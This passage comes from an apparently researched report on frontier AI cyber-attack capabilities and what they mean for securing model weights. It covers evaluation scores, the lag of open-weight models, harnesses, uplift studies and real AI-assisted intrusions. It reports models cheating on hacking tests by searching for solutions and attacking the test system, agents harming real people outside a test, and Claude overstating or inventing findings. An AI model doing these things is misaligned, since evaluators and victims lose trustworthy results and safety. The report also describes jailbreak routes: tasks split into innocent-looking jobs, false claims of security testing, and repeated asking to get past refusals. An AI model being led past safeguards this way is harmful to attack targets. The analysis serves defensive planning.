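|---|---|---|
| Real systems, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Real systems, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Real systems, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Real systems, Elite | 0% | 0% |
| Long attacks with many stages | 27% | 59% |
| Avoiding detection | 51% | 52% |

Both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, so human experts' difficulty ratings only roughly predict how hard a challenge is for a model. Time horizons call for the same caution because they also use human effort as a stand-in for difficulty. AISI found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 percent of tasks, depending on the task suite, even though average performance is rising.

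Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target (one with all its protections in place). OpenAI's own experts did see Astra succeed at this, in an experiment with different targets and a large budget. They gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and an operating system, standard research tools and up to 64 subagents (copies of the model that work on parts of the problem in parallel). The experts supervised for safety but offered no ideas.

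Astra had a working attack on the browser after 29 hours, but the experts found that the browser version it had attacked lacked some of the released product's protections. They asked the model to adapt its attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. The finished exploit ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a web file. Astra also found a way to get from an ordinary user account to full control of the operating system in less than 12 hours. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to rate Astra as its first model with "Critical" cyber capability.

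The biggest gap in AISI's older ranges is that they start the model with access instead of requiring it to break in. An attacker who can get one employee to open a file could use an exploit like the browser one to gain that access.

### Why test results differ from real attacks

Avoiding detection was the only skill in Irregular's tests that did not improve. A thief inside a lab's network has to stay unnoticed until they have reached the weights and moved terabytes of data out. If models get better at breaking in but not at hiding, the risk to a lab that monitors its network closely will grow less than the other scores suggest. This is one company's result for two models, though, and Irregular published few details. AISI said in May that it was adding active defences to its ranges, which should provide better evidence.

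Some scores may be too high because models cheat. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, found that every model it checked sometimes broke the rules of a hacking test. Some searched the internet for the solution, and others attacked the testing system instead of the target. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the share of runs with cheating ranged from 7.8 percent for Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4.

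AISI reads the records of its test runs before publishing results and says that, to its knowledge, no successful cheating has inflated them, though some could have gone undetected. It reports that cheating did significantly affect METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

The tests can also be dangerous to run. In August AISI disclosed that AI agents in a cyber test had acted against real people outside the exercise, and it paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. AISI could resume most of its work by 1 October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). AISI now controls internet access more tightly, which makes the tests safer but less realistic, because a real attacker can look anything up.

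AISI tested Zero Energy with the developers' cyber safeguards switched off. Its results show what the models can do for someone who controls them fully, such as the lab or a thief with a copy of the weights. Ordinary customers use them with the safeguards on. Attackers can avoid the safeguards by using open-weight models, the best of which were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones on AISI's cyber tests in mid-2026.

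## What attacking ability do freely downloadable models give to everyone?

The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, can do roughly what the best closed models could do four to seven months earlier. Since late August 2026, that has included writing working exploits for a current web browser. A lab has to assume that every attacker, even a hobbyist, can use AI at least this capable, a minimum called the capability floor.

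### Why even weak attackers get credit for the best open model

A developer that publishes a model's weights has no more control over the copies than a lab has over stolen weights. In its July 2026 study of open-weight models, AISI points out that this loss of control is permanent. The developer can no longer monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model, and people who have the weights can often easily train the model to stop refusing requests.

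Attackers may not even have to remove a model's refusals. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused one of AISI's hacking tasks, and AISI got past the refusals by asking a few more times. Z.ai, another Chinese developer, held back the weights of its model GLM-5.3 for two weeks in August while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic still bypassed those safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time in simulated tests, using simple techniques, as they report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in that result.

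Freely downloadable models set a minimum level of attacking ability that is available to everyone. That level never falls, because nobody can recall a published model, and it rises whenever any developer publishes a better one. One developer holding back helps only if the others do too.

It is a minimum because stronger attackers may have something better. A state can build its own model, steal one, or train one on a closed model's answers. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, puts this into a simple model. If an attacker finds a substitute for a withheld model at a rate of λ per year, the chance of having one after t years is

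1 − e^(−λt)

Suppose a model's usefulness to an attacker is q, and without its release the attacker would obtain a substitute at a rate of λ per year. Then t years after release, publishing the model has added, on average, q × e^(−λt) to what the attacker would have had anyway. For sophisticated adversaries, Commey uses a rate of 0.95 per year. They would have a 61 percent chance of obtaining a substitute within a year, so at the one-year mark open release adds an average of 39 percent of q. Opportunistic attackers have almost no other way to get a substitute, so their λ is close to zero and release gives them nearly all of q.

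Commey chose these rates for illustration and did not measure them. But with any rates that differ in this direction, open release makes the most difference to the weakest attackers. The floor therefore matters most for the protections a lab has designed to stop attackers at RAND's OC1 and OC2 levels.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

The open-weight lag is the time between the release of a closed model and the release of an open-weight model that performs about as well. AISI measured this lag for V4-Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, each of which may have been the best open-weight model at hacking in its time.

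AISI first used 70 of its narrow tasks, each testing a specific skill. The easiest 18 need a technical background but little security knowledge, and the hardest 8 normally require someone with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro still matched the same models when AISI used its full suite of 96 tasks and raised the limit from 2.5 million tokens per attempt to 50 million per task.

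The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found in its own tests that GLM-5.2's cyber skills were similar to those of Opus 4.6. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

The open models did less well on AISI's cyber ranges. On The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network with a 32-step attack, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older. V4-Pro was more than seven months behind on this test, since it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best models at hacking even when it was new. AISI's overall figure of 4 to 7 months therefore describes GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro, but the floor depends only on the best open model.

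On a cyber range, a model has to keep following a plan over tens of millions of tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to follow a plan through a long task. The difference matters because better software around the model can help it follow a plan but may not supply a missing skill. AISI also has far fewer ranges than narrow tasks and treats the range results as weaker evidence.

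Open models were cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token attempt on a range cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. AISI also compared costs within pairs of models, using narrow tasks that both models always solved. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17, while V4-Pro cost $0.28 and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50.

A lag in months can be converted into a difference in ability. If the time horizon of the best closed models doubles every d months and open models are L months behind, the closed models' horizon is longer by a factor of

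2^(L / d)

At AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, the best closed model could complete tasks about 1.8 times as long as the best open model could if open models lag by four months, and about 2.8 times as long if they lag by seven.

When the lag between open and closed models shrinks, the attacking ability available to everyone is growing faster than that of the best closed models. The midpoint of AISI's estimates of the lag fell from 8 months to 5.5 over roughly a year, so open models made about 14.5 months' worth of closed-model progress in 12 months. At the same doubling time, their horizon would have grown about 8.5-fold, compared with 5.9-fold for closed models.

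This arithmetic assumes smooth progress. AISI warned that its lag figure did not predict how soon open models would match the jump that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

### Kimi K3 in July 2026

On 16 July the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, and it later published the weights. The main outside test, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), found K3 clearly better than GLM-5.2 but well behind the best closed models.

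On ExploitBench, the test with 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. The leading US models averaged 76.2 percent, according to Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. ExploitBench gives credit for partial progress, such as reproducing a crash or gaining the ability to read and write the program's memory. K3's whole score came from partial progress, and it never reached the final stage, running commands of the attacker's choosing. The best closed models reached that stage on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

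On The Last Ones, K3 got to step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best US models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models had succeeded in six or seven. One success in ten is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent, so K3's reliability remains very uncertain. But the one successful attempt shows that an open model can carry out an attack of this length by itself, about three months after Mythos Preview became the first model of any kind to do so. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it initial access.

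UK AISI and CAISI tested the US models with safeguards switched off, and K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. For a criminal who can only rent a closed model with its safeguards on, the US models' advantage over K3 is smaller than the difference in scores, and K3 may even be the better tool. The assessment was preliminary because the way Moonshot hosted K3 limited which tests the two institutes could run.

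### GLM-5.3 and the rise of the floor since August

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, four weeks after K3. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 percent on ExploitBench, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026).

| Model | Weights | Released | ExploitBench score | Source of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Open | June 2026 | 24% | UK AISI and CAISI |
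| Kimi K3 | Open | July 2026 | 32% | UK AISI and CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | August 2026 | 54.4% | Z.ai |
| Leading US models, average | Closed | By July 2026 | 76.2% | Shen |
| GPT-6 Astra | Closed | September 2026 | 100% | OpenAI |

Developers measured their own models in two of these rows, but outside tests also show that GLM-5.3 is a large improvement. Japan's AI Safety Institute found it more than twice as capable of developing exploits as its predecessor, as 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reported. The security company Irregular ran it on 13 multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported that this was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, though still behind the leading closed models.

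Some of GLM-5.3's other scores warrant more caution. In separate tests by Irregular, the model broke its instructions and cheated to reach some of the correct answers (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*).

How close GLM-5.3 comes to the best closed models depends on the test. On CyberGym, a test of finding vulnerabilities, Z.ai reported a score of 84.5 percent, slightly above the 83.8 percent of Anthropic's Mythos 5. *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 came close to the older Mythos Preview in Anthropic's own exploit tests. The blog ai.rud.is rated GLM-5.3 as capable as Mythos 5. That rating is right for CyberGym but probably too generous overall, so a thief who already has GLM-5.3 would still gain something from stealing Mythos 5.

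Epoch AI combines many hacking tests into one index. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) found that GLM-5.3 scores as well as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. This looks like a longer lag than the four months AISI found for GLM-5.2 on narrow tasks, but part of the difference may come from the date to which the lag is measured. On 23 October, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) compared GLM-5.3 with closed models "from 6-7 months ago". Mythos Preview was six and a half months old on that date, but less than five months old when Z.ai was due to publish GLM-5.3's weights.

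The lag grows by a month every month until someone publishes a better open model, and then it drops suddenly. A lab that plans around the average lag will underestimate attackers just after each release.

The most concrete demonstration so far of what freely downloadable models let anyone do is an attack on Firefox, described in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026). Mozilla develops Firefox in public, so its security fixes are visible before users receive them. Ament and colleagues gave GLM-5.3 this public information and up to 48 hours. The model worked out which flaws the fixes repaired, then built a web page that, when opened in Firefox, read a file from the user's computer without any further click. It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, at about $1,000 each, and its fastest attempt took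 12 hours. Neither Z.ai nor any other provider refused or blocked the work, which Ament and colleagues had described as a security exercise.

The attacks needed more than one flaw. In one attempt, GLM-5.3 gained control of memory inside the browser, but another layer of protection blocked access to the file, so it had to add several more stages to the attack. The attacks on the most recent versions also depended on a previously unknown flaw (a zero-day). Mozilla fixed that flaw on 27 October, after Ament and colleagues reported it, which should make similar attacks harder. Similar experiments on Google's Chrome cost around $100,000 and did not produce a successful attack.

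A thousand dollars is an OC1 attacker's entire budget. However, Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on Firefox in total, mostly on preliminary tests and on building a realistic offline copy of the browser's environment. An OC2 attacker, with $10,000, could not pay for that preparation, but an OC3 group could. Once someone shares such a set-up, everyone else needs to pay only the lower price.

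### What small models can detect

In April 2026 the security company AISLE argued that models much smaller than GLM-5.3 and K3 could already do part of what had made Mythos Preview famous. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort isolated the relevant code for flaws that Anthropic had showcased and gave it to cheap models, most of them open-weight.

One of the flaws was a 17-year-old bug in FreeBSD, an operating system. The faulty function copies part of a network message into a fixed-size space without checking that it fits, so it can overrun the space by about 300 bytes. All eight models tested spotted the bug. The smallest uses 3.6 billion parameters (the learned numbers in a model) at a time and costs 11 cents per million tokens.

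The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was harder because it depends on an arithmetic overflow. Only two of the eight models detected the overflow, and one of them, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120b, worked out the complete attack. Qwen3 32B, which had described the FreeBSD flaw correctly, classified the OpenBSD code as robust.

Critics usually reply that finding a flaw in a few lines of code is much easier than finding it in a whole operating system. A commenter in the discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared the small models' task to searching for a needle among two pieces of straw. According to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, the small models succeeded only because the prompts told them where to look and hinted at the problem.

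In AISLE's own follow-up test, Fort ran six models three times each on both the faulty and repaired versions of the FreeBSD function. The models found the flaw in all 18 runs on the faulty code, but also reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code. In a program with 10,000 functions and one real flaw, a model with that error rate would raise more than 6,000 false alarms. The repaired function is an unusually hard case because it looks so much like the faulty one, but even a 1 percent error rate would produce about 100 false alarms.

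Fort had said from the start that the tests did not show small models finding and exploiting flaws unaided. The tests also did not show that a small model could complete the full attack on FreeBSD. That attack needs more than 1,000 bytes of instructions, and the overflow leaves room for about 300. Mythos Preview split the attack across 15 network requests. None of the small models proposed this, but several suggested other ways around the limit, which AISLE did not test.

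In a comment on the LessWrong post *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, Fort distinguished AISLE's full system from these small experiments. Fort says the full system matches and sometimes beats Mythos Preview at finding zero-days in heavily checked software such as OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic. AISLE sells that system, which combines proprietary models with specially trained open ones, according to Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026). Its results are evidence that much of the performance comes from the software around the models, but because the system uses proprietary models too, they don't show what an attacker could do with open models alone.

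### How a better harness raises the floor

A harness is the software that gives a model tools, memory and a way to act over many steps. A harness for finding vulnerabilities might list the functions that handle data from outside the program, show them to the model one at a time, run the program to test each suspected flaw, and discard the suspicions that fail. This addresses both of the small models' weaknesses, because the model doesn't have to choose where to look and the tests remove many of the false alarms. AISLE's *System Over Model* describes a test of such a scanner with six models on both faulty and repaired code. It reports that the small open models were surprisingly good at telling the two apart.

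In *How harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap*, Iozzo compared open models with Anthropic's Opus at finding bugs. The open models did worse on harder programs when they ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, but a good harness (the software that runs a model and gives it tools) closed most of the gap.

How a harness divides work among agents also affects how many vulnerabilities they find. *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (Johnson, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic had teams of AI agents search 15 open-source projects. Agents that worked separately found 21 vulnerabilities using 6.5 million tokens, while agents that shared information found 266 using 27 million, about three times as many per token. Anthropic used closed models, so open ones may gain less.

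Low prices let a harness make up for a weaker model by trying again. One range attempt with Opus 4.6 costs $85, enough for 71 attempts with V4-Pro. If each attempt had an independent 2 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 76 percent. Albert Ziegler of the security company XBOW told Johnson that cheaper models given more time now overtake the leading ones. Six months earlier, he said, an open model would get lost on a long, complex task.

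Repeated attempts don't help when a model always fails at the same step, and they help less where defenders can detect them. An attacker can search a private copy of a browser for flaws a thousand times without anyone noticing, but a thousand clumsy attempts on a lab's live network would probably set off an alarm.

A new harness works with models that people have already downloaded, so a model tested in June may be more capable by December. AISI thinks its results slightly underestimate open models because it did not tune its set-up for them. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) argues that testing a model without its harness and tools materially understates the risk. The consultancy sells cyber defence, but the results above are consistent with its claim.

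More training can also make freely downloadable models better at cyberattacks without a new base model. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all its gains come from post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to use its knowledge on practical tasks. Z.ai writes in its model card *GLM-5.3* that the model's cyber skill grew faster than the company expected during this stage. Others with enough chips and expertise can also train published weights further.

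The main precaution open developers have tried is leaving hacking examples out of training, but this can't remove hacking ability if that ability comes largely from general skill with software, as Anthropic believes. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot removed cyber-related data from its training but kept general coding skills, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026). It planned to publish the weights by 4 November. Ament and colleagues read Moonshot's early test results as a sign that the model might be even better than GLM-5.3 at attacks like the one on Firefox, which would fit Anthropic's view.

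### What an attacker needs besides the weights

AISI and Epoch AI measure the lag between the release of a closed model and its open counterpart, but an attacker also needs time to set the open model up. Commey distinguishes between when an attacker can download a model and when the attacker can use it well. If the open model appears five months after the closed one and a gang takes three more months to set it up, the gang is eight months behind. Nobody has measured this setup time for real criminals. A lab should expect it to vary widely between gangs and plan to stop the gang that adopts a model fastest.

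Part of the delay comes from hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity?*). Even at one byte per parameter, the weights take up 2.8 terabytes of memory, far more than a single AI chip holds. A small group would have to rent chips or pay a company that hosts the model. A hosting company can see what its customers ask for and could refuse to serve them, although none refused Ament and colleagues.

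An attacker who wants complete privacy can run a smaller model on a gaming computer. Epoch AI estimates that models of that size trail the leading ones by up to a year in general ability, so an attacker who insists on working at home has a less capable tool than the larger downloadable models.

Attackers also need skill, because an exploit is only one part of an attack. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, notes that someone using the Firefox exploit would still have to set up a website and get the right people to visit it. Earlier in the autumn, Lambert had argued that GLM-5.3 was as capable as Mythos Preview and that there was little public evidence of much change more than a month after its release. By 30 October, after a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures, Lambert still largely held this view but was nervous about it. The absence of public harm is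 also weak evidence about espionage, because the public would not see a thief quietly copying a lab's files.

### Could chip controls widen the lag?

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, where developers made all the leading open-weight models in these tests. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the US and about 10 percent to China. Developers with fewer chips can't run as many experiments or train models as large. If training keeps getting more expensive, they should fall further behind.

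AISI's figures don't show this yet. The lag shrank between 2025 and mid-2026 while the controls were in force, and Z.ai more than doubled its exploit scores in two months without training a new base model. The lag might have shrunk further without the controls, but they don't affect weights that are already public or prevent a developer outside China from publishing a strong model.

GPT-6 Astra, which broke into AISI's hardest range in every run it completed, came out on 3 September 2026. If open-weight models continue to lag the best closed models by four to seven months, an equally capable one will appear between January and April 2027. It will appear later if open developers need longer to match a jump of that size.

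## How much does AI help real attackers?

AI lets real attackers work faster and pursue more targets at once, but nobody has measured how many more break-ins succeed because of it. A lab's security planners would like to know the uplift, meaning how much more an attacker achieves with AI than without it:

uplift = P(success with AI) − P(success without AI)

The tests by AISI and Irregular measure what a model can do by itself. Reports of real attacks describe what people did with AI, but seldom show what they would have managed without it. A controlled experiment can measure how people perform both with and without AI, and RAND has run one.

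### RAND's trial with 157 people

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial that AISI commissioned to find out how much AI helps attackers who are not experts. The trial ran from September 2025 to January 2026, and its 157 participants were novices and people with technical backgrounds. Half could consult leading chatbots of the time, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the other half worked without AI. Participants attempted three attack chains, each a series of steps that make up a complete attack. The tasks included moving through a network, exploiting an operating system, and finding and using vulnerabilities.

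Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster. The gains in speed were not statistically significant, and neither were most of the estimated gains in completion.

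The trial may have been too small to detect a moderate effect. Suppose 80 of the participants were novices, 40 with AI and 40 without, and about 30 percent of them completed the chain. The difference between the groups would need to be about 20 percentage points to be statistically significant, so a real gain of 18 points could easily go undetected.

AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues think it gave them some basic skills and the motivation to continue, rather than making them better at every step. Refusals also slowed people down. Half of the participants with AI got at least one refusal, and 40 percent of those had to follow up three or more times. An attacker who uses an open-weight model would lose less time to refusals.

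Because the trial included no expert attackers, it can't show what AI adds to a crime syndicate or an intelligence service. Data from a hacking contest suggest that experts can gain a lot, although novices in the trial seemed to gain more than technical participants. Mitchell (2026), in *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies*, reports that the training company Hack The Box compared 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 that did not. Overall, teams with AI completed up to 1.4 times as many tasks as teams without it, but among elite teams the ratio was up to 4.1. Experts may be better at choosing tasks for an agent and noticing its mistakes. But teams that bring AI agents to a contest may also be better prepared in other ways, which a randomised trial would rule out.

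### From chatbots to agents

RAND published the trial on 28 May 2026 and a follow-up that superseded it four weeks later. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, which can run commands itself, using Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. It solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and a person stepped in only when a process froze.

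The models were newer than those in the trial, and they acted on their own instead of advising someone. A novice using a chatbot can go wrong in understanding the advice, carrying it out or reporting back what happened. Attackers benefit from both changes, but RAND's results can't separate the effect of better models from the effect of removing the person.

Nobody was defending the target systems in either study. In the follow-up, one model found and used progress that a different model had left on a target, which made its attack faster and cheaper than one started from scratch. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that future tests need active defenders.

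Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that Claude models had entered real companies' systems in four incidents during testing. These incidents show that models can break into real systems, but not how often they would succeed against well-defended ones.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to target roughly 30 organisations in a spying campaign, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

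The attackers built a harness that divided each attack into small technical jobs and gave them to copies of Claude. Each job looked legitimate by itself. The attackers also told Claude that they worked for security companies and were testing their clients' defences. Claude then mapped the targets' networks, looked for vulnerabilities, wrote exploits, tested stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data. The attackers chose the targets and approved the main transitions, such as the move from exploring a network to attacking it.

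Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. Critics in the security industry doubted this, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*. Anthropic based the estimate on the pace, volume and pattern of requests, so even if it is right, it measures how much of the activity the AI carried out, not how much of the difficulty it overcame. Choosing the right target, for example, takes a person little time but can decide whether an operation is worth anything.

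The labour saved is easier to interpret. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours to find and exploit a vulnerability, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting a database, and a person spent five to twenty minutes reviewing the results. At these ratios, one operator could supervise roughly 20 to 30 attacks at once if no two reviews overlapped.

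The real number was probably lower because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery, so the operators had to check everything it claimed to have found. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, but its evidence comes from models that are now more than a year old.

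The state-sponsored group relied mostly on freely available security tools rather than rare exploits. For this group, AI replaced labour more than it supplied new attack methods.

### What 832 banned accounts used AI for

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It classifies the activity using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques.

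Most of these attackers used AI to prepare for attacks. About 67 percent used it to develop malware, while only 6.5 percent used it to move between machines inside a network, which stealing model weights would usually require. The most common uses of AI in this group therefore did not involve the hardest parts of stealing weights.

That was starting to change during the year. Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score that combined the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential harm. The share of accounts with medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first six months to 56 percent in the second. Attackers used AI more for finding accounts inside a victim's network and less for phishing. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that part of the rise in risk scores may come from Anthropic getting better at detection. The score also measures how worrying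 a case is, so a high score doesn't mean the attack worked.

Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the least skilled attackers used about 16 different techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. Guru and colleagues write that using 16 techniques might have indicated a well-funded, mature operation five years ago. Today, an investigator learns little about who is responsible by counting techniques. The correlation between the number of techniques and the risk score was only 0.27, so the number of techniques accounts for about 7 percent of the variation in risk scores.

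Two attackers who use a similar number of techniques can differ in skill. The count covers only what they used Claude for, and a skilled attacker may do the difficult parts without it. The count also treats crude and expert attempts the same. The Chinese espionage group received the maximum risk score of 100 but used 30 techniques, about as many as each of dozens of medium-risk accounts. Guru and colleagues think the group stood out because its harness let the model link the stages of an attack with little human help.

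### Attacks in 2026

By 2026, criminals and individuals were running campaigns much like the espionage group's. Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The table compares three of them with the 2025 campaign.

| Attacker, as described by Anthropic | Organisations targeted | Known successes |
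|---|---|---|
| Chinese state-sponsored group, 2025 | About 30 | A handful |
| Russian espionage group | More than 20 | Mail records stolen from at least 8 |
| Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | About 50 | Data or access obtained from at least 3 |
| One French-speaking hacktivist | 42 | Internal access to at least 14 |

The hacktivist had the most known successes, but this reflects the targets more than the attacker. The targets were mainly political parties, media outlets, think tanks and their software suppliers, and at least four of the break-ins used the same flaw in the website software WordPress. The attacker ran the campaign for a month without paying for the AI, using access keys stolen from other customers.

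Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding ransoms, used a single stolen developer token (a digital key that programs use to log in) to take full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another case, they broke into a software provider and used that access to steal data belonging to around 200 of its customers. Engineers at AI labs use similar tokens, and the labs also have software providers.

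People still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. In several of the most serious break-ins, a person directed every step, so an attack can be damaging without being autonomous. Some of the automation was new, though, including the Russian group's system for rebuilding malware whenever security software detected it.

Apart from one case of distillation, Anthropic found no misuse of its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, in these operations. The attackers used the weaker Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Attackers can now download open-weight models, such as GLM-5.3, that are at least as capable as some of those.

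### What an AI company can't see

Anthropic sees only the misuse it catches on its own models, and it publishes only some of those cases. It chose the most notable for the threat report and those with enough detail for the account study. The account study could have missed the most dangerous users, because skilled attackers may be harder to catch. If half of all attackers were skilled, and a company caught 50 percent of the unskilled ones but only 5 percent of the skilled, skilled attackers would make up 9 percent of the accounts it banned.

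The published cases may also exaggerate how much AI helps, because an attacker who asks a model a few questions and gives up is not notable enough to include. Anthropic can usually see what Claude did, but it has no comparison group of similar attackers working without AI. It also sells AI for cyber defence, which gives it a commercial interest in the subject.

The public database *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) collects cases from AI companies, security firms, governments and the press. It lists 80 attacks for 2025 and 177 for 2026 up to 17 November. The share in which AI carried out part of the attack, rather than only assisting a person, rose from 16 percent in 2025 to 45 percent in 2026. The totals are counts of published reports, so growing interest in the subject would raise them even if the number of attacks stayed the same. Only 57 of the 289 cases since 2023 were reported by two or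 more independent publishers.

Several government agencies, which don't depend on one company's view of its own customers, reported a change in the autumn of 2026. Britain's NCSC has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). It says the attacks are cheap largely because attackers can combine freely available attack software with cheap open models or AI access from illegal resellers. The software, originally made for testing a company's own defences, directs AI agents through an attack. Attackers reportedly used one such program, Artex, to break into the European Commission in October.

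Switzerland confirmed its first five attacks by AI agents in November, and four succeeded (The Hacker News, *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators*, 2026). Two of the victims operated critical infrastructure. Organisations reported the attacks voluntarily and are more likely to notice and report a break-in than a failed attempt, so the figures don't show that such attacks succeed 80 percent of the time. Italy's incident response team watched AI agents break into a large number of systems within hours.

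Companies that investigate break-ins have seen the same pattern. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers moving from simple prompts to teams of autonomous agents. One of these systems exploited flaws that already had patches, without human input (Markovic, *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, 2026). Microsoft investigated an attack on an internet provider in which the intruder planted backdoors on three servers within 13 minutes (The Hacker News, *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers*, 2026).

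These sources make it hard to attribute the whole trend to one company's detection or publicity. But they don't measure how much AI helped, because some attackers would have broken into some of the same systems without it.

### Do the five attacker grades still hold?

Planners use RAND's grades, from OC1 to OC5, to predict what an attacker can do, and AI makes those predictions less reliable. The French-speaking hacktivist worked alone, like an OC2 attacker, but ran a campaign that Anthropic says would previously have needed a team. Anthropic concludes that an attack's sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is behind it.

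Real attacks provide stronger evidence that AI helps attackers reach more targets than that it helps them break into well-defended ones. AI let one person attack 42 organisations, but RAND's grades describe how likely an attacker is to succeed in a single operation against a defended target. Breaking into 14 poorly protected websites doesn't show that the same person could defeat a lab's SL2 defences. Tests by AISI and Irregular suggest that AI also helps with harder attacks, though most of the tests had no defenders trying to stop the attack.

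A planner should still prepare for some OC2 attackers to perform like OC3, because there are many more of them. Suppose 200 lone professionals and four crime syndicates each try to rob a lab once a year. The lab's defences give each professional a 0.1 percent chance of success and each syndicate a 5 percent chance. The expected number of thefts per year is

200 × 0.001 + 4 × 0.05 = 0.4

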